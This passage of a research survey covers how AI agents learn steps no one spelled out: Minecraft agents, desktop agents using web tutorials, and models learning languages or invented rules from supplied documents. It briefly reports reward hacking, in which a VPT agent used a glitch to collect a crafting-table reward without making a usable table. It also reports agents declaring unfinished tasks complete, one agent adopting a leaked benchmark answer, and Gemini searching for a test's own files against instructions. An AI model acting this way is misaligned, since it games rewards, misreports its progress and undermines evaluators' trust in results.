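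General training on web data appears to help. Gemma 3, a Google model that had already learned from text and images, made an iron pickaxe in 11.2% of games after being fine-tuned on the same recordings, compared with 0.6% for a model trained on the recordings from scratch. Starting from Dreamer 4's own world model raised the rate to 16.9%, so learning to predict video of this particular game helped more than general training did.

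The world model also needed few recorded keystrokes. With keystrokes for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video, it gained at least 85% as much accuracy in predicting the effects of actions as it did with keystrokes for all of them. This supports VPT's idea that most of the learning can come from video without keystrokes.

Agents can also learn the wrong behavior from hand-set rewards. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that one VPT agent used a glitch to collect the reward for a crafting table without making a usable one, which held it back in later steps. Agents that started from the model trained on early-game videos didn't do this. They already tended to make real tables, which led to larger rewards.

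Milestone rewards are still in use. *Decoupling Planning and Control for Instructable Agents* (2026) scores its agent on the diamond task by adding up rewards for logs, planks, pickaxes and iron. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) divides the same task into ten milestones. Milestones specify sub-tasks to an agent if it is trained on them, but not if they are used only to measure its progress.

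SIMA 2 is a Gemini model that plays from the screen with a keyboard and mouse. The SIMA Team trained it on human play and rewarded tasks in other games, and kept Minecraft out of that training to test how far Gemini's general knowledge of the game would carry over. SIMA 2 can also practise in a new game on tasks that another Gemini model proposes and scores. If that model proposed building a furnace because it had learned about furnaces from the web, the step would count as unspecified, since no designer or user had described it.

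*A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes the best example so far of agents working out the steps for themselves. Four agents started in a random world with the goal of killing the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss. Like Voyager, they wrote programs for Mineflayer. Their general instructions were to build tools and keep notes, and included no game strategy. They had iron tools and diamonds within two hours, and killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes.

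The agents could search the web, but none of their programs did, and they never mentioned it in their chat, so most of what they knew about Minecraft probably came from training. This was a single run, on Easy difficulty, so it doesn't show how reliably such a team would succeed.

| System | Where it learned the steps | What people supplied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPT | Online video, then practice | Rewards for 15 items | Diamonds in almost 20% of ten-minute games |
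| Voyager | GPT-4's training data, then practice | Ready-made commands and a prompt leading from wood to diamond | Got about as far along the chain as DreamerV3 |
| DreamerV3 | Practice alone | Rewards for 12 items and simpler controls | Diamonds in all ten training runs |
| Dreamer 4 | Recorded play, then imagined practice | Rewards for 20 tasks and a list of 25 instructions | Diamonds in 0.7% of hour-long games |
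| Gemini 4 Argon team | Training data, then practice | Ready-made commands | Diamonds within two hours and the dragon within 28, in one run |

The results are not a ranking, because the controls and time limits were so different.

### The arithmetic of a chain

An agent can be good at every step and still usually fail to reach the end. If the steps succeed or fail independently and the agent gets one try at each, the chance of completing the chain is the product of the chances for each step:

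P(chain) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Eleven items come before the diamond. If the agent gets each one 90% of the time, it ends up with an iron pickaxe in 0.9¹¹ of its games, or about 31%. Dreamer 4 got there in 29.0%, so its average over the eleven steps was just under 90%. Its actual steps varied much more than that:

| Item | Games in which Dreamer 4 got it | As a share of games with the previous item |
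|---|---|---|
| Stone pickaxe | 90.1% | |
| Iron ore | 66.7% | 74% |
| Furnace | 58.1% | 87% |
| Iron ingot | 39.5% | 68% |
| Iron pickaxe | 29.0% | 73% |
| Diamond | 0.7% | 2% |

The last column is approximate because a player can get some items out of order, but it shows where improvement would matter. If Dreamer 4 had never failed at anything up to the stone pickaxe, its diamond rate would have risen only from 0.7% to about 0.8%, while doubling its success at the last step would have doubled the diamond rate.

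Retries change the calculation a great deal. If an agent has a chance p of completing a step on each try, its chance of completing it within k tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For a chain of eleven steps, this gives:

| Chance per try | One try at each step | Up to two tries | Up to three tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 31% | 90% | 99% |
| 70% | 2% | 35% | 74% |
| 50% | 0.05% | 4% | 23% |

Retrying a failed step helps much more than restarting the whole chain. If each step has a 90% chance of success, two attempts at the whole chain would give a 53% chance of completing it, compared with 90% if each step could be retried once.

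The formula assumes that the agent notices each failure and keeps what it has already collected. In Minecraft, a player who dies drops everything. The Gemini team's agents died 605 times, and 22% of the team's programs ended in an error, but the team could usually recover. One agent drowned while carrying all twelve items needed to open the way to the dragon. That agent and a teammate each sent a third agent the exact location, and the third agent collected the items two and a half minutes before they would have disappeared.

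Retries also help only if the agent has some chance of getting the step right. The dragon killed the team's players 69 times. Crystals on top of tall pillars kept restoring its health, but no agent pointed this out until about 21 hours into the run, nearly eight hours after the team had opened the way to the dragon. The team then spent just under five hours destroying the crystals, and killed the dragon 39 minutes after the last one broke. Faldor and colleagues note that the model had extensive knowledge of Minecraft, and the crystals are a standard part of this fight. If that knowledge included the crystals, the difficulty was in recognising that destroying them was part of the job.

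### Finding the ore

An agent can learn from a wiki how deep diamonds usually lie, but not where the nearest one is in a newly generated world. Many agents have avoided this problem, though their scores don't show it. Mineflayer gives programs the positions of blocks behind solid rock, so an agent can search for diamond ore and go straight to a piece it has never seen. The Gemini team had this help too.

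*EviCraft* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much access to hidden blocks helps agents find diamonds. It gave the same agents the same worlds and tools, but in one condition the tools could use only blocks that the agent had seen or touched. Three mid-sized models found a diamond in 76% to 94% of hour-long runs when their tools could read hidden blocks, and in 32% to 40% when they could not. The strongest model tested, Kimi K3.1 Pro, found one in 72% of runs without access to hidden blocks, a lower rate than any of the three weaker models achieved with it.

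To find where the difference arose, Yi and colleagues started one model at different points in the chain with everything it needed for the next stage. When the stage involved only crafting or visible materials, the model succeeded in 148 of 150 attempts with ordinary sight and 149 with hidden blocks revealed. When it had to find something out of sight, such as iron, diamonds or a fortress, it succeeded in 41 of 150 attempts with ordinary sight and 125 with hidden blocks revealed.

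The agents' instructions covered the general method, giving the depths at which ores form and recommending a pattern of side tunnels, and the agents did dig. People using the same commands and information found a diamond in 22 of 30 attempts, compared with 11 of 30 for the model, so the information was enough to do much better.

Extra time helped less than the retry formula predicts. Doubling the limit to two hours raised one model's diamond rate from 32% to 46%. If the second hour had been a fresh, independent attempt, the rate would have been about 54%. It should have been even higher, because most of the runs without a diamond after the first hour already had an iron pickaxe. A run that finds no diamond in the first hour is probably digging in a poor place or searching badly, and either problem can continue into the second.

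## Desktop software: looking up instructions online during a task

The agents that killed the Ender Dragon could search the web but never did. Desktop software is better suited to studying how agents look up instructions, because programs have manuals and online tutorials, and a script can check whether the agent completed the task. Most of this research uses OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks on a Linux desktop, in programs such as the Chrome browser, the LibreOffice office suite and the image editor GIMP.

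Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, discuss one of these tasks. A user of Impress, LibreOffice's presentation program, can barely see the slide number and asks for it to be red. The request leaves out a step. The number belongs to the master slide, a template behind the ordinary slides, so the agent has to open the master view to change it. An agent that doesn't know this has to:

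1. Notice that it lacks a step, perhaps because its first attempts have no effect.
2. Write a query, such as "change slide number colour in Impress".
3. Choose a page from the search results.
4. Read the page and pick out the instructions that apply.
5. Match those instructions to the screen, for example by finding the View menu.
6. Act: open the master view, select the number, make it red and close the view.
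7. Check that the number on the ordinary slides is now red.

Researchers call the matching *grounding*, which means turning a written instruction into the right action, such as a click at a particular point on the screen. In most experiments, the agent does only some of these seven things itself, so a success rate means little unless the reader knows which ones.

### Noticing the gap and finding a page

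Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Symphony*, built an agent that covers the whole sequence. One model chooses the actions, and a second reviews a summary of the run and a few key screenshots to decide whether the agent is on track. If the agent is acting at random or looping, the second model reports a "Lack of Tutorial". The agent therefore detects a gap in its knowledge mainly by getting stuck, so an agent that carries out the wrong procedure without getting stuck might never trigger the report.

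When it goes off, the first model writes a "how to" question and passes it, with the current screenshot, to a third model. The third model searches in a separate browser, so it doesn't disturb the user's windows, and its instructions encourage it to compare several pages. It then either writes a step-by-step tutorial, which stays in the context for the rest of the task, or reports that it found nothing useful. In one example, the agent got stuck because the version of Chrome differed from the one it had learned about in pretraining. It finished the task after getting a tutorial.

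With OpenAI's GPT-5, this system scored 65.8% on OSWorld, compared with 62.6% for Agent S3, a rival system using the same model. The two systems also differ in memory and other tools, so the gap doesn't measure the value of search alone.

A vague query can lead an agent to the wrong instructions and spoil the rest of the task. Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *R-WoM*, give the example of "fork chatgpt", where forking means making your own copy of a software project. A search for this might return general tutorials on forking instead of the procedure for the site the agent is using. The researchers had a model rewrite the queries and re-rank the results. With both steps, the right tutorial was among the top five results more than 85% of the time on one set of tasks and more than 90% on another. However, they searched a collection of tutorials they had compiled themselves, which is much easier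 than searching the open web.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DocOS*, did use the open web. Their 817 tasks cover rarely used functions in 20 applications, such as creating a run configuration from a template in the programming tool PyCharm. The agent had 15 steps in a browser to find the official page and then 50 steps to do the task. The researchers also ran the tasks both with no page and with the correct page supplied.

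| Model | Found the page | Completed the task with no page | Completed after its own search | Completed with the correct page supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELab-Zero-4B | 3.2% | 4.3% | 4.4% | 4.8% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 2.5% | 16.7% | 17.3% | 18.0% |
| MAI-UI-8B | 2.9% | 10.2% | 11.0% | 12.0% |
| Aguvis-7B | 0.0% | 1.9% | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 1.5% | 5.3% | 5.6% | 5.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42.2% | 4.0% | 4.2% | 4.4% |

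Agents often reached the right website but stopped in the wrong part of it. The scoring was also strict, since a page counted as found only if its address contained the target page's address. A different page with the same instructions would have counted as a miss.

Strict scoring cannot explain the last column, though. Even when given the correct page, no model scored as much as two points higher than it did with no page. These models had more trouble using the manual than finding it. Qwen3-VL-8B found the page far more often than the others but still completed only 4.2% of the tasks.

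The failed runs in DocOS give some idea of why. Some agents opened the right menu but stopped without changing the setting. Others didn't enter a required mode, such as an edit mode, so their later actions had no effect. Forgetting the master view in Impress is the same kind of omission. Longer tasks were also harder, as expected when each step can fail. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the best of the six, completed 30.9% of tasks with up to four steps and 13.1% of those with eight or more.

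All six models are small, with 4 to 8 billion weights. Their results show where an agent can fail but are a poor guide to how often the best current agents fail.

### Following a tutorial

Nguyen and colleagues supplied a tutorial with each task, so the agent didn't have to notice that it needed instructions, search for them or choose among the results. Their OSWorld-Tutorial covers 360 OSWorld tasks. For 110 of them, a person chose a web tutorial and confirmed that it worked by following it to the end. No single page covered any of the other 250 tasks, so Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash used the request and the opening screen to search the web and write a tutorial for each, which nobody checked.

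ScienceBoard-Tutorial does the same for 169 tasks in six specialist programs. Gemini wrote all of these tutorials because the researchers found no online guides to individual tasks in such niche software.

The table shows average success over three runs. The agents had up to 50 steps for the everyday tasks and each task's own limit for the scientific ones. The last column gives the gain as a share of the tasks the model failed without a tutorial.

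| Tasks | Model | No tutorial | With tutorial | Gain in points | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | Qwen3-VL-8B | 34.5% | 45.6% | 11.1 | 17% |
| Everyday | Qwen3-VL-32B | 44.9% | 51.7% | 6.8 | 12% |
| Everyday | Qwen3.8-27B | 65.7% | 68.2% | 2.5 | 7% |
| Scientific | Qwen3-VL-32B | 14.8% | 36.1% | 21.3 | 25% |
| Scientific | Qwen3.8-27B | 29.0% | 44.2% | 15.2 | 21% |

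Qwen3-VL-8B gained almost nothing from the correct manual page in DocOS, but it gained 11 points from a tutorial in Nguyen and colleagues' OSWorld tests. One likely reason is that they used a separate model for grounding, so the agent only had to write something like "click the red button" and the other model located the button on the screen. The OSWorld tasks also use more common functions than those in DocOS.

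The tutorials may be another reason. Gemini could see the screen, so it in effect did some of the matching in advance by naming the actual objects in the task, such as a file called 1.png on the desktop, while a web page can only describe a feature in general.

To test how much this matters, the researchers had Gemini write tutorials for the 110 tasks that already had one from the web. Qwen3-VL-32B completed 63.8% of these tasks without a tutorial, 68.7% with the web tutorials and 74.7% with Gemini's. In a version of the agent where the same model proposed several actions and then chose between them, the two kinds of tutorial worked about equally well, at 74.5% and 75.0%.

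One of the researchers also compared 20 pairs of tutorials by hand and preferred Gemini's in 17. Four of the 20 web tutorials left out a step that the task required. The one for the slide number, for example, never opens the master view. Annotators had already completed each of these tasks by following the web tutorial, but they were experienced computer users and probably filled in the missing steps without noticing. A smelting manual written for people who already run a furnace could easily have the same kind of gap.

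The Gemini tutorials are weaker evidence about learning from the internet. Gemini was instructed to write out any formula or code the task needed, and to give the answer if the task was a question, so in some cases it may have done part of the work itself. Comparing agents with and without these tutorials cannot separate the effect of information Gemini found online from that of information it already had.

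### Why stronger models gain less

On the everyday tasks, better models gain less from a tutorial. A model that already succeeds two thirds of the time has less room to improve, but this explains only part of the pattern. The weakest model's gain from a tutorial equaled 17% of its failures without one, compared with 7% for the strongest model.

A better explanation is that the stronger model already knows most of what the tutorials contain. Chrome and LibreOffice are widely documented, so a good model has probably learned the steps in pretraining. The results on scientific programs support this explanation, because the same Qwen3.8-27B gained 15 points there. The benefit of tutorials seems to depend more on how much the model already knows about the particular program than on how strong it is in general.

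On the 110 everyday tasks, tutorials from the web hardly changed Qwen3.8-27B's score, which was 75.3% without them and 76.2% with them. The score with tutorials varied by about four points between runs. For a model like this, looking up how to do a common task in a common program may not be worth the time.

Results also varied between the scientific programs. With tutorials, Qwen3.8-27B went from 46.2% to 79.6% in KAlgebra, a mathematics program, and from 56.3% to 79.3% in ChimeraX, which displays molecules. In TeXstudio, an editor for technical documents, it stayed at 12.5%. ChimeraX has a command line, and the tutorial for adding a scale bar is little more than the command to type. Such a tutorial may help so much because the agent has very little to match to the screen.

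Another possible reason for the small gains is that many of a stronger model's remaining failures have nothing to do with missing instructions.

### From a good plan to a finished task

Mei and colleagues asked three models to plan 40 tasks and had one of them, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compare all the plans with a reference procedure taken from tutorials. The plans matched the reference 50% to 65% of the time without tutorials and 85% to 95% of the time with them. The second range overstates how well the models planned, since a model that has just read a tutorial can repeat its wording, but the models clearly understood what they had read.

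Better plans did not reliably lead to more finished tasks. On 87 OSWorld tasks, retrieved tutorials raised the success rate of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-VL-72B from 26.4% to 30.8%. The two Claude models did slightly worse with tutorials. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, dropped from 28.5% to 27.8%. These models are old, but newer models show the same gap between planning and finishing.

Mei and colleagues tried to close this gap with a world model. Before each action, the agent used the tutorial to predict in writing what would happen over the next few steps, then chose the most promising action. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate rose to 38.5%.

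Nguyen and colleagues examined which part of this method helped. In their version, the agent proposes three actions, and the same model, acting as a judge, picks one. When both the agent and the judge had a tutorial, Qwen3.8-27B completed 71.0% of the everyday tasks. Adding written predictions of the future did not help further.

Because the predictions might have been wrong, the researchers replaced them with real outcomes. They carried out each proposed action on a copy of the computer, continued for up to three steps, and showed the judge the resulting screenshots. This brought no significant improvement when a tutorial was provided, but without a tutorial, seeing the real results of two steps raised Qwen3-VL-32B from 47.4% to 50.6%. Tutorials and foresight therefore seem to supply some of the same information.

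The judge still made bad choices even though it could see the real outcome of every option. To find out why, the researchers had Gemini sort 2,116 failed runs by cause. The most common problem was that the agent misjudged whether the task was complete. Typically, the judge decided that an unfinished job met the request and ended the run. In one case, it accepted a workspace in the code editor VS Code that still contained unwanted folders.

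The next most common problem was losing track of what was left to do. The judge would often repeat an action that had already failed. Gemini sorted the problems, so the exact ranking may be wrong, but the examples are clear enough.

The retry calculation in the Minecraft case depends on the agent detecting each failure. An agent that treats a failed task as finished will not try again or look for a better page, however many steps it has left.

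### Learning from videos

Written instructions often leave out what the screen looks like. Videos show it but, like the Minecraft videos, lack the keystrokes. OpenAI used the Minecraft videos to train a model's weights. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Online Videos at Inference Time for Computer-Use Agents*, instead put short demonstrations into the context of an agent already working on a task.

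The system turns the task into a YouTube query and keeps English videos shorter than ten minutes. A model narrows these down by title and description, then checks the transcript and ten frames from each remaining video to confirm that it shows the right program. This removes videos that only show someone talking or that show the wrong operating system.

The system then finds moments when the picture changes and has a model infer what the person did, such as clicking on cell B2. It drops aimless actions, splits the rest into short sequences and labels each with what it achieves, such as finding every occurrence of a word in a spreadsheet. Before each action, the agent looks through the labels, compares the best candidates in more detail and chooses one demonstration to follow, or none.

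Looking up videos online during a task raised the success rate on OSWorld from 41.0% to 43.1%. The system found useful videos for only 211 of the 361 tasks, and on those the rate rose from 46.8% to 50.3%. That is about seven more tasks, so chance could account for a good part of the gain.

The researchers also ran *ablations*, experiments that each remove one component to measure its contribution. Each ablation eliminated the gain. The score on the 211 tasks was 45.6% without the screenshots, 45.8% with a whole video instead of short sequences, and 46.6% with the aimless actions left in.

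A second test used WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic copies of websites. The success rate rose 4.2 points, from 47.3% to 51.5%. Instead of videos from YouTube, this test used videos that other researchers had recorded to cover the skills WebArena requires, though they didn't match the tasks exactly. The larger gain is therefore weaker evidence of what an agent can learn from the internet, because people had chosen the relevant skills in advance.

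Most of the improvement came from tasks on GitLab, a site for managing software projects, where success rose from 33.9% to 44.1%. The agent could already use a discussion forum, and its score there barely changed. With only transcripts, its forum score fell from 60.2% to 53.6%, so advice that an agent doesn't need can lower its performance somewhat.

Adding text tutorials also lowered the OSWorld score in the video study, from 41.0% to 39.0%, so getting some text about the right topic is evidently not enough. Tutorials helped every model that Nguyen and colleagues tested, but the two studies used different agents and different tutorials. In the video study, a search tool summarised whatever it found into one long document, whereas Nguyen and colleagues used tutorials that a person had tried out or that Gemini had written for the particular screen.

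### Missing, outdated and misleading pages

Often no suitable page exists. The video system found nothing useful for 150 OSWorld tasks, even though these involve some of the most widely used free software. To make up for missing tutorials, Mei and colleagues turned about 2,000 recorded runs of other tasks into about 1,300 new tutorials. These helped modestly. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's score rose from 45.8% to 46.1% when it simply received the tutorials, and to 49.3% when it used them with the full world-model system.

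A page can also describe a different version of the program. Nguyen and colleagues told Gemini the exact version of each program, but it still suggested a menu entry from another version of LibreOffice. An agent's own knowledge also goes out of date, as with the Chrome example in OS-Symphony. When the screen doesn't match the instructions, the agent has to work out whether it has the wrong page or is in the wrong part of the program.

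Incomplete instructions are harder to spot because everything in them may be true. One user wanted to raise the maximum volume in the video player VLC from 125% to 200%. Gemini's tutorial gave the steps for changing the setting but omitted that VLC has to restart before the change takes effect, so an agent could follow every step and still fail.

A small omission in a tutorial can use up all of an agent's steps, as happened in a task in the astronomy program Celestia. The agent was asked to go to Neptune. The tutorial's instructions were to select Neptune in a list and then press G, double-click or use the right-click menu, but they left out the click on the main view needed before pressing G. When the agent pressed G, the keystroke went to the list, which jumped to Gonggong, a dwarf planet whose name begins with G. The agent had only five steps and ran out before trying the other options.

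In the experiment with real foresight, the agent tried all three options on copies of the computer, saw that only the right-click menu worked, and finished in four steps. Trying things out can therefore make up for a faulty page, provided that mistakes do little harm. This is usually true of software, where the computer is easy to copy, but it would not be true of a furnace.

Some pages explain a slightly different task. One user wanted an empty line after each sentence in a paragraph, but the web tutorial only explained double spacing. Double spacing might look about right at a glance, which is a problem for agents that are already poor at judging whether they have finished. In DocOS, Liu and colleagues also found that agents relied on blogs and other unofficial pages with incomplete instructions, even when the official manual was available.

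### What the best current agents score

The models in these experiments are well behind the frontier. R&D World (2026) lists June 2026 scores on OSWorld-Verified, the corrected version of OSWorld that Nguyen and colleagues also used. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 both scored 85.0%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78.7%. OpenAI puts human performance at 72.4%, according to the technology news site DevStyler. Qwen3.8-27B, with tutorials and a judge, scored 71.0% on nearly the same tasks.

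The comparison is rough because the models had different step limits and different *harnesses* (the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions). Still, the best models do better without a supplied tutorial than Qwen3.8-27B does with one. They have presumably learned much of what the tutorials contain.

Newer scores come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of the model of that name. Three of the tests in it correspond to different parts of the sequence:

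| Test | What it measures | GPT-6 Astra | Best Claude model listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | Finding information through long web searches | 91.5% | 90.8% (Opus 5) |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | Finding the right item on a crowded screen | 92.7% | 87.3% (Fable 5) |
| OSWorld 2.0, offline tasks | Completing longer desktop tasks, with partial credit | 72.6% | 70.2% (Opus 5) |

The first two scores are much higher than the failures in DocOS would suggest. Small models were bad at finding the right page and at turning instructions into clicks, but frontier models now seem good at both. Frontier models would very likely do far better on DocOS, though Liu and colleagues didn't test any. BrowseComp scores somewhat overstate how well models search, because models can answer some of the questions from memory.

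The desktop score is harder to interpret because these OSWorld 2.0 tasks are the ones that work without internet access, so an agent can do them without looking anything up. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, and its failures could come from errors in carrying out the work or checking it. None of the three tests measures whether an agent realises that it needs to search, or requires it to find an unfamiliar manual and follow it. Strong scores on the separate parts make success at the whole task more likely, but they don't show how often an agent would succeed.

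Leaked answers are another problem for any test that allows web access. Wang and colleagues sampled 100 medical exam questions and found that for 60 of them, Google's Gemini Deep Research had visited pages containing both the question and its answer. In one case they describe, another agent found a leaked answer and immediately adopted it, abandoning its own reasoning. They recommend running tests in closed environments, keeping some questions private, and publishing search records so that others can check them.

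Leaked answers probably matter less for desktop tasks than for exam questions, since the agent still has to leave the computer in the right state. But a published solution could tell it exactly what to do, so Nguyen and colleagues told Gemini never to search for the test's own materials when writing tutorials. They note that Gemini still searched for the files from the task about empty lines between sentences.

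## Unfamiliar languages and invented rules: learning from a document supplied with the task

A desktop agent can fail because it never finds the right page. Researchers can rule out this cause by putting the right document in the model's context before the task starts. If the document covers something the model cannot have learned in training, success is a case of *in-context learning*, the use of new information or examples in the context to do something the model could not do without them.

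Giving a model a manual is almost the same as telling it the steps, so they are unspecified only in the weak sense that the user's request leaves them out. The model still has to find them in the document and realise that they apply. An agent that has just downloaded a smelting manual is in the same position.

### A language with one grammar book

In 2023 Tanzer and colleagues introduced Machine Translation from One Book (MTOB), a test of translation between English and Kalamang. The language has virtually no web presence, according to *Cartridges* (2025), a paper that uses the same test. The model gets a grammar of Kalamang, a word list and 375 Kalamang sentences with English translations. Tanzer and colleagues argued that a model with this material in its context could learn to translate a language it had never seen.

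Aycock, Stap and colleagues point out in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024) that the Kalamang grammar is about 500 pages long and was written to describe the language to linguists, not to teach it. They put the number of Kalamang speakers at 200 and note that this grammar, from 2022, was the first. More than half of the world's languages have a grammar and a dictionary, but most have very little translated text, so a model that could learn from a grammar would be useful for many other languages.

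MTOB also tested a person who had studied the same material, but the comparison with models is weak. There were only 50 short, easy test sentences in each translation direction, and the person could learn from them during the test. In a later evaluation by Google's Gemini team, the same person, who was not fluent in the language, rated both the model's translations and their own.

### Examples or explanations

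Aycock and colleagues tested whether the models had learned the grammar or mainly used the translated sentences printed in the book. They separated the translated example sentences and word pairs, which made up less than a fifth of the text, from the explanations that made up the rest. They then gave different parts to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model whose context was large enough for the whole book.

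The scores below are in chrF++, which measures how much a translation's characters and words overlap with those of a human translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. They are not comparable with BLEU scores.

| Material in the context | Length in tokens | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Word list only | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
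| Examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Examples with word-by-word analysis | 22,700 | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| A few examples chosen for each word | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

Adding 81,300 tokens of explanation to the examples made no real difference to translation into English. It raised the score for translation into Kalamang by 3.6 points, but the researchers got most of that gain just by laying out the examples more clearly. The best score into Kalamang came from a prompt less than a hundredth as long as the book, with examples chosen for the words in the sentence being translated.

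The explanations alone still doubled the score for translation into Kalamang, but the gain may have come from the Kalamang words they mention rather than from any grammar the model learned. Across all their prompts, Aycock and colleagues found that scores rose with the share of the test's vocabulary that appeared in the prompt, and that the explanations gave no significant advantage beyond this. They had few prompts to compare, so they could have missed a small benefit.

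The researchers also fine-tuned NLLB, a translation model with 1.3 billion weights, on the book's example sentences. After an hour of training on one graphics processor, it scored 34.2 translating into Kalamang, about the same as Gemini with the whole book. Translating from Kalamang, it scored 28.6, well below Gemini.

Gemini could already translate into Guarani to some extent, and the whole grammar book lowered its score on that task from 26.6 to 22.2. The examples alone lowered it to 25.8. As with the desktop tutorials, a document about the right subject can make a model worse at something it can already do.

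Aycock and colleagues did find that adding a summary of Kalamang's general features, such as its word order, to the examples helped Gemini slightly on two tasks. The first was labelling the parts of Kalamang words with their meanings and functions, such as "fish" and "object". Gemini labelled 46.1% of the parts correctly with the examples and the summary, 45.4% with the examples alone, 40.1% with the whole book and 21.0% with only the explanations. The second task was telling real Kalamang sentences from scrambled ones.

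Vocabulary also matters in invented languages. *ConlangBench* (Jeong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 21 of them, including Klingon and Esperanto. Some borrow their words, so a model can guess that "dignitate" in Interlingua means "dignity". Others, such as Kotava, have made-up words. For translation into English, the researchers supplied the closest dictionary entry for each word in the sentence. This raised the score of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B by an average of 9.8 points for the languages with made-up words and 5.1 points for those with borrowed ones.

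### Applying a rule to a particular sentence

A model that gets little from a grammar book may be failing to find the relevant rule or failing to apply it. Artificial languages let researchers study the second problem separately. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026) gave models a formal grammar that completely defines two invented languages and how their sentences correspond. The models needed no other knowledge, but their accuracy still fell markedly as the grammar grew and the sentences got longer. In most of their errors, they picked the wrong word from the target language, made up a new word, or left a word untranslated.

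Pei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Grammar*, found that models do much better when someone has already applied the rules to the sentence. They worked with Xibe, which has about 30,000 speakers in China, and Chintang, which has about 5,000 in Nepal. Linguists had marked up sentences in both languages to show how the words relate, and a program used these markings to select the grammar rules each sentence needed.

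One version of the prompt listed the rules and dictionary entries. The other arranged the same material into steps, building up from the smallest phrases to the whole sentence, with blanks for the model to fill in with meanings. For Chintang, an automated judge scored translations by the small model Qwen3-4B up to 23 points higher, out of 100, with the steps than with the list. Gains for Xibe were smaller, and the smallest model tested did not benefit consistently.

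Part of this gain probably comes from the steps showing the model which words belong together, information that a list of rules does not provide. When the researchers trained models to write such analyses themselves, the models learned the format but often got the content wrong, and their translations improved much less.

So grammatical explanations can help a model, but it may need someone to work out how they apply. Pei and colleagues cite 2025 work by Zhang and others that found that models had difficulty retrieving the right rule and using complex ones. Smelting instructions could cause similar trouble. A worked example for the same ore and furnace would probably help a model more than a chapter on the chemistry of iron.

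Gemini 1.5 Flash dates from 2024, and the largest model in Pei and colleagues' experiments has 31 billion weights. The strongest models of late 2026 may learn far more from explanations, but these experiments did not test them.

### Invented laws, games and manuals

CL-bench, the test from the opening section that GPT-5.1 could hardly do at all without the documents, covers many more kinds of material than languages. Domain experts spent about 20 hours on each of its 500 contexts and the tasks that go with it. With the documents, the ten models that Dou and colleagues tested solved 17.2% of the tasks on average:

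| Material | Example | Tasks | Average | Best overall model, GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist knowledge | The law of a fictional country | 663 | 17.9% | 25.3% |
| Rule systems | A new game or programming language | 566 | 17.3% | 23.7% |
| Procedures | A product manual | 471 | 18.5% | 23.8% |
| Data and simulations | Measurements of electrons in a magnetic field | 199 | 11.8% | 18.1% |

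One procedure task concerns SkyNet Logistics, the invented drone delivery service. A user urgently wants drone D-998 to take hazardous goods to Sector 4 in gusting wind, and demands a command to bypass the safety checks, though none exists. Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use such a command and offered a safe alternative. But it left out the command that requests airspace clearance, which the documentation makes mandatory, and failed to fill in the drone and the destination. The user had never mentioned airspace clearance, so this necessary step appeared only in the document.

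Dou and colleagues sorted the failed answers by type of error, and one answer could have several types. GPT-5.1 ignored relevant material in 55.3% of its failed answers, misused it in 61.5% and broke formatting instructions in 35.3%. The weakest models ignored material more often, in about 66% of their failures, but misused it at about the same rate as the others. Better models therefore seem to overlook less of the document, but they don't seem much better at interpreting what they notice.

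Longer inputs lowered every model's score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored more than 20 points lower on the longest inputs than on the shortest. Letting GPT-5.1 reason for longer raised its score only from 21.2% to 23.7%. GPT-5.2, a newer model, scored 18.1%, partly because it more often failed to follow a chain of causes or broke a stated constraint.

CL-bench has no human scores. The experts who wrote the material already know the answers, and other people may lack the background to understand it. Models often fail its tasks, but the results don't include a comparison with a person who has an hour to read the same manual.

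### How the scoring turns small mistakes into failures

To grade an answer, a judge model checks it against a list of yes-or-no requirements called *rubrics*. The answer counts as a solution only if it meets all of them. A task has 16.6 rubrics on average, so the calculation is the same as for a chain of steps in Minecraft. If each rubric has the same chance p of passing, independently of the others, the chance of solving a typical task is:

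P(solved) = p¹⁶·⁶

| Chance of passing each rubric | Chance of passing all of them |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0.3% |
| 80% | 2.5% |
| 90% | 17% |
| 95% | 43% |
| 99% | 85% |

A model could therefore meet nine out of ten requirements and score about the same as the average model on CL-bench. Raising its success rate on each requirement by five percentage points would more than double its score.

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* that GPT-5.1 passed 76.0% of the rubrics and solved 22.6% of the tasks. The formula predicts that it would solve only about 1%. The failures are concentrated in part of the test because some tasks are easier than others and some have far fewer rubrics.

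Many failures are near misses. GPT-5.1 failed 281 tasks by missing exactly one rubric, and counting those as solved would raise its score from about 23% to 37%. Whether such answers deserve credit depends on the job. A flight plan without airspace clearance is unusable, but a report with one misplaced heading may be fine.

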